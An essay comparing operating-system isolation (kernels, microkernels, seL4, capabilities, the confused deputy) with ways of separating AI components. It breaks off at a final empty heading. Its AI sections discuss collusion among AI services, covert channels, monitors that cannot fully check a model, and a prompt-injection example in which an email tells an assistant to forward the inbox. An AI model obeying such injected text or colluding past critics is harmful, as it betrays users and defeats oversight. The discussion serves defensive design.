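# Process isolation, microkernels and least privilege as models for separating AI components

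## What a protection boundary is and why it matters for AI built from parts

Process isolation is how an operating system keeps running programs from interfering with one another. A laptop may run several hundred programs at once. Some have bugs and one may be malicious, yet a crash in a photo viewer leaves an open spreadsheet unharmed. A microkernel extends this approach by shrinking the part of the operating system that has full power over the machine, and the rule of least privilege extends it by giving each program only the permissions its task needs. Engineers developed the basis for these methods on the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, whose users had no particular reason to trust each other.

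Developers now assemble AI systems from parts too. One language model (a neural network trained to continue text) writes a plan, others search the web, write code or review the result, and ordinary software connects them. What stops one part from corrupting, spying on or impersonating another?

In an operating system, a protection boundary is a limit on what a component can read, write or do, enforced by something the component cannot alter. The enforcement matters most. Dividing a program into functions organises it, but any function can still overwrite another's data, because they all run in the same memory with the same permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made a similar point in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, arguing that a mechanism users can deliberately bypass may prevent mistakes but has little value as protection.

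### Comprehensive AI Services

The most developed case for building advanced AI out of parts is called Comprehensive AI Services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the common picture of superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals. He proposed instead a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task. Some would translate text or recognise images, others would design and test new services, and together they could cover whatever people might want a general agent to do. One of his main examples was a translator, which may draw on very broad knowledge of the world but only turns one string of text into another. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) restates the idea for language models, describing large models that hand subtasks to smaller specialists. He points to Biomni, a Stanford system in which one language model coordinates 150 biomedical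 tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. His later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, treats intelligence as a resource that people can steer through structured workflows.

The safety case depends on two main mechanisms, and both require the services to be actually separate. The first is control of information. A component cannot pass on information it does not have, however obscure its internal codes, so developers who control what enters each component can limit the whole system without understanding its internal workings. The second is independent checking. Drexler argued that collusion gets harder as components become more numerous and more varied in their knowledge, histories and roles, and that a single dissenting critic could expose a deceptive answer. But if a proposer can edit the critic's verdict, or get the missing information through another channel, adding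 components does not help. Drexler's discussion of collusion explicitly assumes that developers can constrain what information reaches each system during its development and use. He did not expect every division of labour to provide such constraints. He thought specialised modules inside a translation system, for example, would have soft partitions, chosen for efficiency and not to restrict any part.

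### How a computer keeps two programs apart

Computer memory is a long row of numbered locations, and an unprotected processor will read or write any of them for any program. The early remedy, from the late 1950s, puts a small piece of hardware between the processor and the memory. As Saltzer and Schroeder describe it, a register holds two numbers, a base and a bound. When a program uses address A, the hardware checks that 0 ≤ A < bound and, in most versions, adds the base to get the real location. With a base of 40,000 and a bound of 10,000, a program can use addresses 0 to 9,999, which correspond to locations 40,000 to 49,999, and it cannot reach any other memory.

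The check would be worthless if any program could load that register. So the processor keeps one extra bit of state, and the instruction that loads the register works only while the bit is on. Current processors keep this arrangement but call the two states kernel mode and user mode. Every instruction works in kernel mode, but those that would change memory protection or control devices directly don't work in user mode. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, and applications run in user mode.

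Modern machines use page tables instead of a single base and bound. The kernel divides memory into pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and keeps a separate table for each process, which is a running program with its own private memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which a circuit called the memory-management unit translates into physical ones using the running process's table. The table lists the physical page for each virtual page and what the program may do with it. Two programs can therefore both use virtual address 8,200,000 and reach different physical memory.

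Suppose a banking program keeps a password at that address, and a hostile program on the same machine tries to read it by executing a load instruction for address 8,200,000. The memory-management unit splits the address into a page number, 2,001, and a position within the page, 3,904. It looks up page 2,001 in the hostile program's own table, because the kernel selected that table when it last gave the program the processor. The table has no such entry, so the unit raises a page fault. The processor abandons the instruction, records the offending address, switches to kernel mode and jumps to a routine whose location the kernel fixed in advance. That routine first checks whether the fault has a legitimate cause, such as a page that belongs to the program but is currently on disk. It finds none, so on Unix-like systems the kernel sends the program a "segmentation fault" signal, which normally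 ends it. If the table had contained an entry for page 2,001, the load would have returned the hostile program's own data, because none of that program's addresses map to the memory that holds the bank's password.

A program that could touch only its own memory would be of little use, so it uses system calls to reach other resources through the kernel. To open a file, a program puts the operation's number and arguments where the kernel will read them, then executes a special instruction. That instruction both turns on kernel mode and moves execution to an entry point set by the kernel. Because the two always happen together, the program never runs its own code with the kernel's powers. Kernel code checks the arguments and whether this user may open this file, then opens it or refuses, and returns to user mode. Programs also use system calls to send messages to other programs and to set up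 memory that two processes share.

The kernel identifies a caller from its own record of which process is running, so a process can't impersonate another by giving its name. The kernel can also deliberately allow access across the boundary, such as when a debugger with sufficient permission asks to read another process's memory. The hardware provides the means to enforce a policy but doesn't ensure that the policy is a good one.

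### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The general account of what such machinery has to achieve comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel behind the study had to assume that one of them was an enemy with a valid account and the ability to write programs. Its proposal was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of authorised uses. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any working version:

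- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The study's example of failure is the Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its bounds register confined a user's program to its own memory, but the program had to call GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the bounds check suspended. That violated the second requirement. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would violate the third, because the system and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The system was also vulnerable to tampering, as a number of successful penetration exercises had already shown.

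Anderson put little faith in the alternative of hiring people to attack a system and then repairing the flaws they found. Every known team had broken in, and a team that failed would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. The same reasoning applies to AI. A language model that screens another model's output may be a useful filter, but it is not a reference monitor, even if it rarely errs, because nobody can completely analyse or test a network with billions of parameters.

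Anderson also observed that any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. Security engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For the banking program and its hostile neighbour, this base is the processor with its memory-management unit and the entire kernel, including every device driver that runs in kernel mode. "Trusted" here means that users depend on these parts, whether or not the parts are trustworthy.

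### Four design principles

Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of them are relevant to separating AI components.

*Least privilege* means that every program and every user has only the privileges needed to do the job. This limits the damage from an error and shortens the search for its cause, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege. Capability systems, which give each program unforgeable tokens for access to particular objects, apply this rule most strictly.

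*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since then.

*Economy of mechanism* is the principle that a design should be small and simple. This is good advice for any software, but it is especially important for protection. Users notice and report ordinary bugs, such as arithmetic errors in a spreadsheet, but a flaw that allows forbidden access can go unnoticed for years because ordinary users don't attempt such access. Finding that kind of flaw takes line-by-line inspection.

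*Least common mechanism* means sharing as little machinery as possible among users. Anything shared, especially a shared variable, may carry information from one user to another, and it has to satisfy everyone who depends on it. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore preferred to supply a new function as a library that each user runs as if it were their own, rather than as part of the supervisor (their term for the kernel). A user who distrusts the library can then substitute another.

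Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and engineers have followed some more than others. Looking back after almost four decades, Smith (2012) found that least privilege was thriving, while most of the field had given up on economy of mechanism and complete mediation. Economy of mechanism suffered because companies sell new features, which add complexity, and complete mediation suffered because no single firewall or filter sees enough of a modern network to judge all its traffic. In his view, least common mechanism had survived less by intention than because computers became too cheap to be worth sharing. Large AI models partly reverse that change, since they cost enough to run that many services share one, which brings back the old concern about shared mechanisms.

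### The confinement problem

Preventing unauthorised access does not control what a program does with data it is allowed to have. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service that someone else wrote, and used the term "confinement problem" for the difficulty of keeping the service from leaking that data to its owner. The service can leak data in obvious ways, such as remembering it until the owner calls, writing it to a file or sending a message. It can also hide a few bits in the bill, or signal one bit at a time by opening and closing a file that a second program keeps testing. Finally, it can vary how much it computes and uses the disk, so that another program can read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind of path, which was not intended to carry information at all, a covert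 channel. His rules for confinement require the service to keep no memory between calls, and any untrusted program it calls must be confined too. To block covert channels, the supervisor can also slow the service down or add unnecessary disk accesses until the timing reveals nothing, but this may be inefficient, and Lampson allowed that a customer might accept a limit on the rate of leakage instead.

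Drexler's safeguards against collusion closely resemble these rules. He too favours services that keep no memory between problems and receive only the information their task requires. His principle that a component cannot pass on information it lacks holds up well under Lampson's analysis. But the principle offers no protection when a component has the information and runs on the same machine as one that should not get it.

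### Tokens, agents and tool calls

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words that it handles as numbers. Its *context window* is the span of tokens it can take into account at once. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched documents usually sit in that window as a single sequence. The network computes in stages called *layers*. In the usual design, every layer reads from and adds to one running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*.

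An *agent* is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on what the model writes. It acts through *tool calls*, in which the model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to read a particular file. Ordinary software around the model recognises the request, carries it out and places the result in the context window. This is much like a system call, since the model produces only text and something outside it determines whether anything happens.

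The analogy with operating systems is weaker for data returning to the model. In *prompt injection*, a document or tool result contains text that the model treats as an instruction. For example, an email might include a line telling any AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and an agent that sorts mail may comply, using permissions it legitimately holds. A kernel uses its own records to identify which process made a request, but a context window holds only tokens, so the model has to infer from them whose instructions to follow.

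Connections between models may become harder to police. *Orchestrating Intelligence* predicts that models will come to exchange internal vectors instead of text, and an enforcer could then intercept every message without being able to tell what it was letting through. The same essay notes that a model specialising in coordination could direct enormous resources with few abilities of its own. Such a model's permissions matter more than its skills. Isolation also doesn't address Drexler's 2019 warning that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, since this could happen entirely through interactions that the policy allows.

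### Five questions about any separation

Kernels, agents, model services and the modules inside a network differ so much that a comparison needs common terms. Five questions supply them:

1. Who sets the policy?
2. What enforces it, and can the component alter the enforcer?
3. Does every interaction pass through the enforcer?
4. What do the components still share?
5. What does the separation cost?

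For two ordinary processes, the machine's owner or administrator sets most of the policy through user accounts and file permissions. The kernel and the memory-management unit enforce it. Every memory access goes through the memory-management unit, and every system call goes through the kernel. Because the processes run in user mode, they can't tamper with either one unless the kernel has a bug. The processes still depend on the same kernel, so a flaw there endangers both. They also compete for the same processor, caches and disk, and Lampson found covert channels in this kind of sharing.

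Each crossing of a protection boundary adds a small overhead. A request to the kernel requires a switch into kernel mode and back, and data that two functions in one program could have shared may need to be copied between processes. The overhead is negligible in a system of a few large programs, but an operating system that moves its own drivers and file systems into separate processes incurs it on a large share of its operations. Kernel designers have long disagreed about whether the protection is worth the overhead.

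## Microkernels and monolithic kernels: what isolation cost and what it prevented

Monolithic kernels and microkernels differ in how much of the operating system runs in kernel mode. A monolithic kernel such as Linux runs device drivers, file systems and networking code there, with full privileges and in one memory space. A microkernel keeps only a few basic mechanisms in kernel mode and runs drivers and file systems as ordinary processes. The idea goes back at least to 1969, when Per Brinch Hansen and his team finished a system for the Danish RC 4000 computer, built around a small message-passing nucleus. The long dispute over the two designs is useful for thinking about AI components because engineers measured the overhead of the extra protection boundaries and, less completely, the damage they prevent.

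### One file read on two kernels

Suppose a program asks for the first 4,096 bytes of a file that is on disk but not yet in memory. On a monolithic kernel, the program makes a system call and the processor enters kernel mode. The kernel's general file code looks up the open file and calls a function in the file system, which finds the disk blocks that hold the data and calls the disk driver. The driver writes a command to the disk controller, and the program sleeps while the disk works. Once the data is in memory, the controller interrupts the processor, the driver marks the request as complete, and the kernel copies the bytes into the program's buffer and returns to user mode. The file code, file system and driver communicate through ordinary function calls. They pass each other pointers to shared structures, such as the cache of recently used disk blocks, and nothing checks that a function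 touches only the structures it is supposed to use.

On a microkernel, the same request becomes a series of messages. The program sends one to the file server, which is another process. The kernel delivers it and switches the processor to the file server's page table. The file server finds the right blocks and sends a message to the disk driver, a third process, which can access the disk controller's registers and little else. When the controller raises its interrupt, the kernel sends the driver a message. The driver replies to the file server, which replies to the program.

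*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) measures the overhead of the messages by counting switches. Calling a service in a monolithic kernel takes two mode switches, one into kernel mode and one out. Calling a service on a microkernel takes four, plus two context switches, in which the kernel changes from one process's memory to another's. The file read calls two services, the file server and the driver, so it needs eight mode switches and four context switches, not counting the interrupt.

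If a bug makes the disk driver write through a bad pointer, the write succeeds in the monolithic kernel. It may damage a cached block that the kernel later saves to disk, or the record of which user owns a process. Any crash may come minutes later in unrelated code. An attacker who can choose the pointer and the value can take over the machine. On the microkernel, the address is missing from the driver's page table, so the memory-management unit raises a page fault and the kernel stops the driver. The disk is unavailable until something restarts the driver, but programs that don't need the disk keep running.

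The driver can still return the wrong bytes or overwrite good blocks on the disk, because its job is to read and write blocks. It may also get around the page table through its device. Many devices use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them write to memory without going through the processor's memory-management unit, so a driver could tell its device to overwrite the kernel. Preventing this requires an IOMMU, separate hardware that applies similar checks to devices.

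Drivers deserve this much attention because they cause so many failures. In the early 2000s, they caused 85% of Windows XP crashes, and Linux drivers had up to seven times the bug rate of other kernel code.

### The 1992 debate

On 29 January 1992 Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor in Amsterdam, posted a message headed "LINUX is obsolete" to an online discussion group for users of MINIX, the small microkernel system he had written for teaching. Linux was less than a year old. Tanenbaum wrote that among people who designed operating systems the debate was over and microkernels had won. He thought speed had been the only real argument for monolithic kernels, and that measurements of a microkernel called Mach had refuted it. He called Linux "a giant step back into the 1970s" and criticised it for depending so heavily on one family of Intel processors. O'Reilly's *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate* (1999)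 reprints the exchange.

Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, conceded that microkernels were nicer and that Linux lost on theoretical and aesthetic grounds. But Linux was available, and he would not have started it if the GNU project's kernel had been ready. He also thought MINIX was a poor example of microkernel design, because its file system could not properly handle several requests at once. A monolithic kernel can do this with almost no extra work, since each process runs the kernel's code for its own requests and programmers don't have to build message queues. Tanenbaum answered that a multithreaded file system was only a performance hack, with no benefit on a small PC running one job. He had designed MINIX for machines that students could afford, some of which had no hard disk.

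Containment, now the main argument for microkernels, hardly comes up in these opening posts. The argument is that if each service can damage only its own memory, a program has to trust only a small kernel and the servers it uses, rather than the whole operating system.

The best technical argument for a monolithic kernel is that its components can easily share data. A file system and a memory manager both need a record of which parts of a file are in memory. In one memory space, they can use the same table and take turns with a lock. Separate processes each need their own copy, and a protocol to keep the copies consistent even if one process crashes halfway through an update. A microkernel therefore makes the kernel simpler but can make the whole system harder to write. One participant in the 1992 thread, writing from Georgia Tech, expected a monolithic kernel to be easier to build but also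 easier to turn into a mess as people modified it.

### Why Mach was slow

Tanenbaum's evidence on speed turned out to be weak. Liedtke (1993), in *Improving IPC by Kernel Design*, timed messages between two processes on a 50 MHz Intel 486. Mach took about 115 microseconds to deliver eight bytes, and Liedtke's own microkernel, L3, took 5.2. He noted that programmers had started to avoid message passing because it was slow. Some removed the boundary between processes and the kernel. *In-Kernel Servers on Mach 3.0* describes changes to the Mach kernel and its Unix server, which held most of the operating system, that let the same server program run either as a separate process or in kernel mode. Calls to the server were about three times as fast in kernel mode, but isolation no longer prevented the server from corrupting the kernel. AI developers may face a similar temptation if models work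 faster by exchanging internal vectors instead of text.

Liedtke first calculated the minimum time a message could take. The essential steps took 20 instructions and 127 processor cycles, including 107 cycles to enter and leave kernel mode. Changing memory spaces also emptied a small cache of page-table entries, and refilling it took at least 45 more cycles, which brought the minimum to 172. He set a target of 350 cycles and reached 250.

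Several techniques made L3's message passing fast. L3 passed short messages in the processor's registers; without this, an eight-byte message would have taken 49% longer. Most microkernels copied longer messages twice, first into the kernel and then out to the receiver. L3 copied them once, by temporarily mapping the receiver's buffer into a kernel-only window in the sender's address space. Without this, a 4,096-byte message would have taken 157% longer.

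A buffer shared by the two processes would also have needed only one copy, but Liedtke rejected that for security reasons. A sender could change a message after the receiver had checked it, and the buffer could serve as a hidden channel outside the kernel's control.

In *On µ-Kernel Construction* (1995), Liedtke argued that Mach was slow because of its implementation, not because it was a microkernel. A trivial call to the Mach kernel took 900 cycles on a machine whose hardware needed 107, while the same call on L3, his own microkernel, took 123 to 180. Other researchers had found that programs had more cache misses on Mach than on a monolithic Unix. Liedtke reanalyzed their figures and concluded that Mach itself caused the extra misses by using too much of the cache. He inferred this by ruling out other explanations, without a new experiment, though L3 did show that a message path could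 fit in less than one kilobyte of cache.

The same paper gave microkernel designers their guiding rule. A function belongs in the kernel only if moving it outside would make the system's required functions impossible. This left memory spaces, threads of execution, message passing and reliable identifiers. Liedtke also set two requirements for any system that runs software of doubtful trustworthiness:

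- A programmer must be able to build a subsystem that no other subsystem can disturb.
- One subsystem must be able to reach another over a channel that no third party can corrupt or listen to.

Drexler's independent AI critics would need both from whatever platform runs them. To make his kernel fast, Liedtke had to design it around a particular processor, which made it less portable. Even moving from the 486 to the compatible Pentium affected algorithms in about half of the kernel's modules.

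### Linux on top of L4

Message timings are a poor measure of performance on ordinary work, so for *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems* (1997), Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues adapted Linux to run as a process on L4, the successor to L3. They changed only the processor-specific part of Linux. On a standard benchmark suite, the adapted version's maximum throughput was 5% lower than that of Linux running directly on the hardware. They also tested MkLinux, a version of Linux on a microkernel derived from Mach. Its loss of throughput was five times as large when the Linux part ran inside the kernel and seven times as large when it ran as a separate process.

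The 5% figure measures the overhead of putting a boundary underneath Linux. Härtig and colleagues ran Linux as one large server, so its file systems, network code and drivers still shared a single memory space, and a faulty driver could corrupt the file system just as before. Dividing Linux into separate servers would have required many more messages. The Linux developer Ingo Molnar (1997) complained on a mailing list that their paper was largely misleading because L4 in this form was just a library for passing system calls along. He understated L4's role, since it kept Linux out of kernel mode altogether, but he had a point that it was doing little of the work.

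On later processors, the switches took less time relative to the work around them. Trustworthy Systems' *Microkernel Performance Metrics* lists an L4-family message as taking 250 cycles on the 486 in 1993 and 121 on a Pentium in 1997. In the keynote *Why change the kernel ...?*, Heiser (2025) estimated the overhead for a system actually divided into servers. He assumed a high rate of 61,000 system calls a second, with two round trips between processes per call and 1,000 cycles per round trip. That comes to 122 million cycles a second, or about 4% of one 3 GHz core. This rough estimate counts only the switches, and a badly divided system could easily need more than two round trips per call, but it suggests that speed is no longer the main obstacle for most uses.

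### Breaking drivers on purpose

Tanenbaum's group later built MINIX 3, a new version designed for reliability. *Reorganizing UNIX for Reliability* (Herder, Bos and colleagues, 2006) reports that nearly the entire operating system runs as user-mode servers and drivers on a minimal kernel. *Isolating Untrusted Extensions* (Herder, 2007) puts that kernel at under 5,000 lines. MINIX 3 separately restricts each of a driver's powers, including the instructions it can execute, the device registers it can use, its DMA transfers, and the kernel services and processes it can call. Separate memory spaces were not enough, because drivers have to exchange data with other processes. MINIX 3 therefore has "memory grants", each of which identifies an exact range of bytes and the access allowed to it.

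The group tested this by fault injection, deliberately damaging a program to imitate programming mistakes. They altered the drivers' machine code, for example by changing the address an instruction used or the condition that ended a loop. In one series they put 800,000 faults into each of three drivers, 100 at a time, and waited a second after each batch to see what happened. The drivers crashed 18,038 times without ever crashing the operating system. Herder, Bos and colleagues (2009) reported a larger series, with 3,400,000 faults in four Ethernet drivers, including drivers that used DMA. No fault crashed the operating system, but it hung once, which they attributed to buggy hardware.

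This is strong evidence that the boundaries contain accidents. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because randomly changing an instruction is unlike searching for a harmful request that the system will allow. Herder and colleagues had also used such tests to find and repair weaknesses in their isolation, so the clean result comes from a system already tuned against this type of fault. Ethernet drivers are also a fairly easy case, since network protocols are designed to tolerate some data loss.

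Containing a crash is more useful if the system can then recover. MINIX 3 has a "reincarnation server" of about 2,000 lines that restarts failed drivers. The MINIX 3 team (2007) found that recovery was often invisible to applications, but that the recovery method depended on the type of driver. After a network driver restarts, the usual protocols resend lost data. If a printer driver crashes halfway down a page, there is no good way to determine which lines were printed. The team designed the server for transient and intermittent failures. Restarting does not fix a driver that crashes every time it receives a certain request.

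### How many Linux flaws would a microkernel have stopped?

Biggs, Lee and Heiser examined all 115 Linux kernel vulnerabilities that a public database rated critical in late 2017, meaning a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. For each one, they asked what an attacker could have achieved if the same function had run on a microkernel-based system. No such system with all of Linux's functions existed, so they imagined one built on seL4, a microkernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. They also imagined a bug-free application that needed network access, file storage and a display, and judged each flaw by what it would do to that application. Two of them classified the flaws independently, and the third settled disagreements. They could not classify three flaws because too little information was available.

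| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by separation alone | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated if the kernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but attackers can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was an arithmetic mistake in a driver for a type of wireless peripheral. An attacker could send a crafted packet that made the driver copy far too much data, which on Linux could crash the kernel or let the attacker run code with kernel privileges. On the imagined system, the same attack would give the attacker control of a process that could talk to the Wi-Fi server and do little else. Only verification would have helped with a mistake in how Linux handled memory pages on some Nexus devices, because the kernel has to handle pages under any design.

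One of the five unaffected cases involved a touchscreen driver. The driver had only the access it needed, which was to a shared hardware bus, but the hardware let anything on that bus replace the phone's unsigned firmware. An attacker who did this would be in control before the kernel started.

Heiser helped develop seL4, and his co-authors worked at the same institutions, so the classification deserves some scrutiny. Biggs and colleagues emphasized their finding that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical, but that figure includes the 43 that would still let an attacker read or alter something. The 40% that the design would eliminate is a more useful figure.

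Even that depends on judgement. The paper argues that a flaw in the ext4 file system should count only as a loss of service, because a careful application would have encrypted its files, but its full list of results also classes the flaw as a threat to confidentiality and integrity. The paper gives no rate of agreement between the two raters. Its margin of error of about nine percentage points accounts for the small sample but not for mistakes in classification.

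The comparison also favors microkernels because it sets the actual record of Linux against an ideal design that nobody had built, with well-isolated servers and an application that trusts them as little as possible. Splitting Linux up would require a great deal of new code and many new protocols. These would have flaws of their own, which the study doesn't count. The sample also covers the history of Linux unevenly, since 74 of the 115 flaws have identifiers from 2016 or 2017. Some choices worked against microkernels, though, such as treating any loss of control over the display as serious.

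I trust the direction of the result much more than the percentages, which depend on the authors' judgement. The direction follows from the fact that a driver without access to kernel memory cannot overwrite it.

### A kernel with a proof

Separation depends on the kernel, so a flaw there defeats every boundary at once. But a small kernel makes it realistic to meet Anderson's third requirement, complete analysis. The seL4 microkernel meets it with a formal proof that software checks step by step.

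The central theorem is that the kernel's C code is functionally correct, meaning that it does what a precise specification describes for each kernel operation. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that this rules out whole classes of common flaws, including stack overflows, out-of-bounds array accesses and kernel crashes. Code can correctly implement a bad specification, so further proofs show that the specified kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. Other tools prove that the compiled binary behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

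The availability result depends on an unusual design in which seL4 never allocates memory for itself after start-up. A process that wants a new page table or thread must supply the memory from its own allocation, so no process can starve another by making the kernel run out. This follows the principle of least common mechanism, because the processes share the kernel's code but not a pool of kernel memory.

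The original proof covered 8,500 lines of C. It took 200,000 lines of proof script and 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. By 2026 the kernel had 10,000 to 12,000 lines, and the proofs had grown to well over a million.

The proof assumes that the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct, and that the processor works as documented. An attack such as Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby locations, breaks that last assumption. The proof also leaves out timing, so it can't rule out timing leaks. As of March 2026, it applied only to systems using a single processor core and did not yet cover the newer mechanisms for rationing processor time. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was also unfinished and was due by the middle of the year.

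The proof also does not cover software running on top of the kernel. A file server on seL4 can still lose files, and the kernel will correctly enforce whatever policy it is given, even if that policy is bad.

Heiser ruled out verifying Linux in a post on his blog microkerneldude, *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), because the effort of verification grows with roughly the square of the specification's size, and Linux is thousands of times larger than seL4. He concluded that monolithic systems are irreparably broken from a security standpoint. His argument about effort is good, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Most organisations need security that is good enough against the attackers they face, at a price they can afford, and Linux has often provided that.

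### seL4 and Linux in 2026

Linux came to dominate the market for general-purpose systems, and by July 2025 it had reached about 40 million lines of code. Heiser counts roughly ten critical Linux exploits a year. Microkernels became common in places that users rarely see. One commercial version of L4 had shipped on more than 1.5 billion devices by early 2012, mostly in phone modems, and Apple's security coprocessor runs another version of L4. The macOS kernel is a hybrid that combines a modified Mach with Unix code.

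seL4 itself now runs in national security systems and, since 2024, in electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited participants to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. A failed attack proves little by Anderson's standard, but here it supplements a proof.

The kernel is hard to use because it provides no file system, network or drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most successful deployments have involved its creators or their former students. His group addresses this difficulty with LionsOS, a system for embedded devices made of small isolated modules, most of them under 500 lines. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside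 its own virtual machine, with some loss of speed. LionsOS is simple partly because it is less flexible. The designer fixes the modules and their permitted connections in advance, which suits a car or a payment terminal better than a laptop.

Small size alone is no guarantee. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, all commercial systems based on microkernels.

### When AI models look for the flaws

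The labour of inspecting millions of lines of kernel code has held back attackers as well as defenders, but AI models are reducing it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

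Faster exploitation is already a problem for a large kernel. Biggs and colleagues' most optimistic estimate was 0.5 bugs per thousand lines, which implies about 20,000 bugs in 40 million lines and about five in a kernel of 10,000 lines. Most bugs are not security flaws, but an attacker may need only one that is. Defenders can use the same models, and if they find and fix most of the serious flaws first, Linux could become considerably safer without changing its structure. But they would have to keep doing this as the code grows, and a fix protects only the machines that install it.

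Within the assumptions of its proof, the verified seL4 kernel has no buffer overflows, so a capable attacker would look at the processor, the start-up code, the unverified multicore version and, above all, the drivers and servers. Those may well have flaws, which makes containment more useful, because a system designed on the expectation that some components will be compromised can limit what the attacker gains from each one.

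AI could also reduce the work needed to build such systems. The seL4 proof took so many person-years because people constructed most of it by hand. If a model writes a proof, a comparatively small checking program can confirm each step, so nobody has to trust the model. Early trials with LionsOS suggest that automated tools can already verify modules of a few hundred lines, provided that seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. People would still have to write the specification, or at least read it closely enough to know that it describes the system they want.

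## Capabilities: giving a program only the permissions its task needs

Even a perfectly isolated program can do harm with permissions it legitimately holds. The standard example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In about 1977, a compiler there destroyed the company's billing records, even though its code did exactly what its programmers had intended. Hardy (1988) described the incident in *The Confused Deputy*, which gave this kind of failure its name.

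### The compiler and the billing file

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

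The same directory contained (SYSX)BILL, the billing file. One user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and debugging text replaced the billing records.

A system of this type keeps an access list of who may use each file and checks each request against that list. Here the check worked as designed. But the compiler was running with both the user's permissions and its own, and its request contained only a file name, without specifying which permissions to use.

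Stricter lists don't solve the problem. If the engineers had limited the licence to (SYSX)STAT, the billing file would have been safe, but a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and wrecked the statistics. If the system had instead required both the user and the compiler to have permission, both files would have been safe, but the compiler could no longer have recorded statistics, because the people running it had no right to write to that file. The compiler also couldn't sensibly check the names itself, because its output code predated the directory SYSX, some users might have a good reason to send output there, and the set of sensitive files could change at any time.

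To fix the problem, Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, the engineers would give the compiler a capability to (SYSX)STAT when they installed it. A user who wanted debugging output would open a file with their own permissions and pass the resulting capability to the compiler. The compiler would then write statistics through one capability and debugging output through the other, without looking up either file by name. A user could not use the compiler to destroy the billing file, because they would have no capability to that file to pass. Unix users do something similar when they type `> notes.txt`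 after a command. The shell opens the file with the user's permissions before the command starts, and the command receives an open file instead of a name.

### From Dennis and Van Horn to object capabilities

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in a 1966 paper, *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. Their capability combined a pointer to an object, such as a block of memory, with the operations its holder could perform on that object. The supervisor kept a list of capabilities for each computation, and programs referred to them by position. A program could produce any number, but 7 would refer only to the seventh entry in its own list, and only the supervisor could write to that list, so programs could not forge capabilities. Unix file descriptors, the small integers that stand for open files, work the same way, and Shapiro (2004) gives them as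 an example of capabilities in ordinary systems in a lecture. Across a network, where no single kernel can keep the list, a random token too long to guess can serve as a capability.

A program that holds a capability can pass it to another program (delegation) or pass a weaker version (attenuation), such as read-only access to a file that it can write. Revocation takes an extra component. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob a file for a day. She sets up a small forwarding program, called a caretaker, that relays requests to the file, and gives Bob a capability to the caretaker. When she switches the caretaker off, Bob's capability becomes useless, and so does any copy he has given to Carol.

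*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) develops the object-capability model, which applies these ideas inside a program. An object can use another object only if it holds a reference to it. It can start with that reference, get it by creating the other object, or receive it from something that already holds it, but it can't look it up by a global name. A programmer can therefore trace references to work out the most an object could ever reach, without trusting the object's code. Miller's larger aim was to let separately written programs cooperate without damaging each other. He treated access control and concurrency control as parts of that problem, since both go wrong when components share state that nobody deliberately gave them.

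### Revocation, confinement and usability

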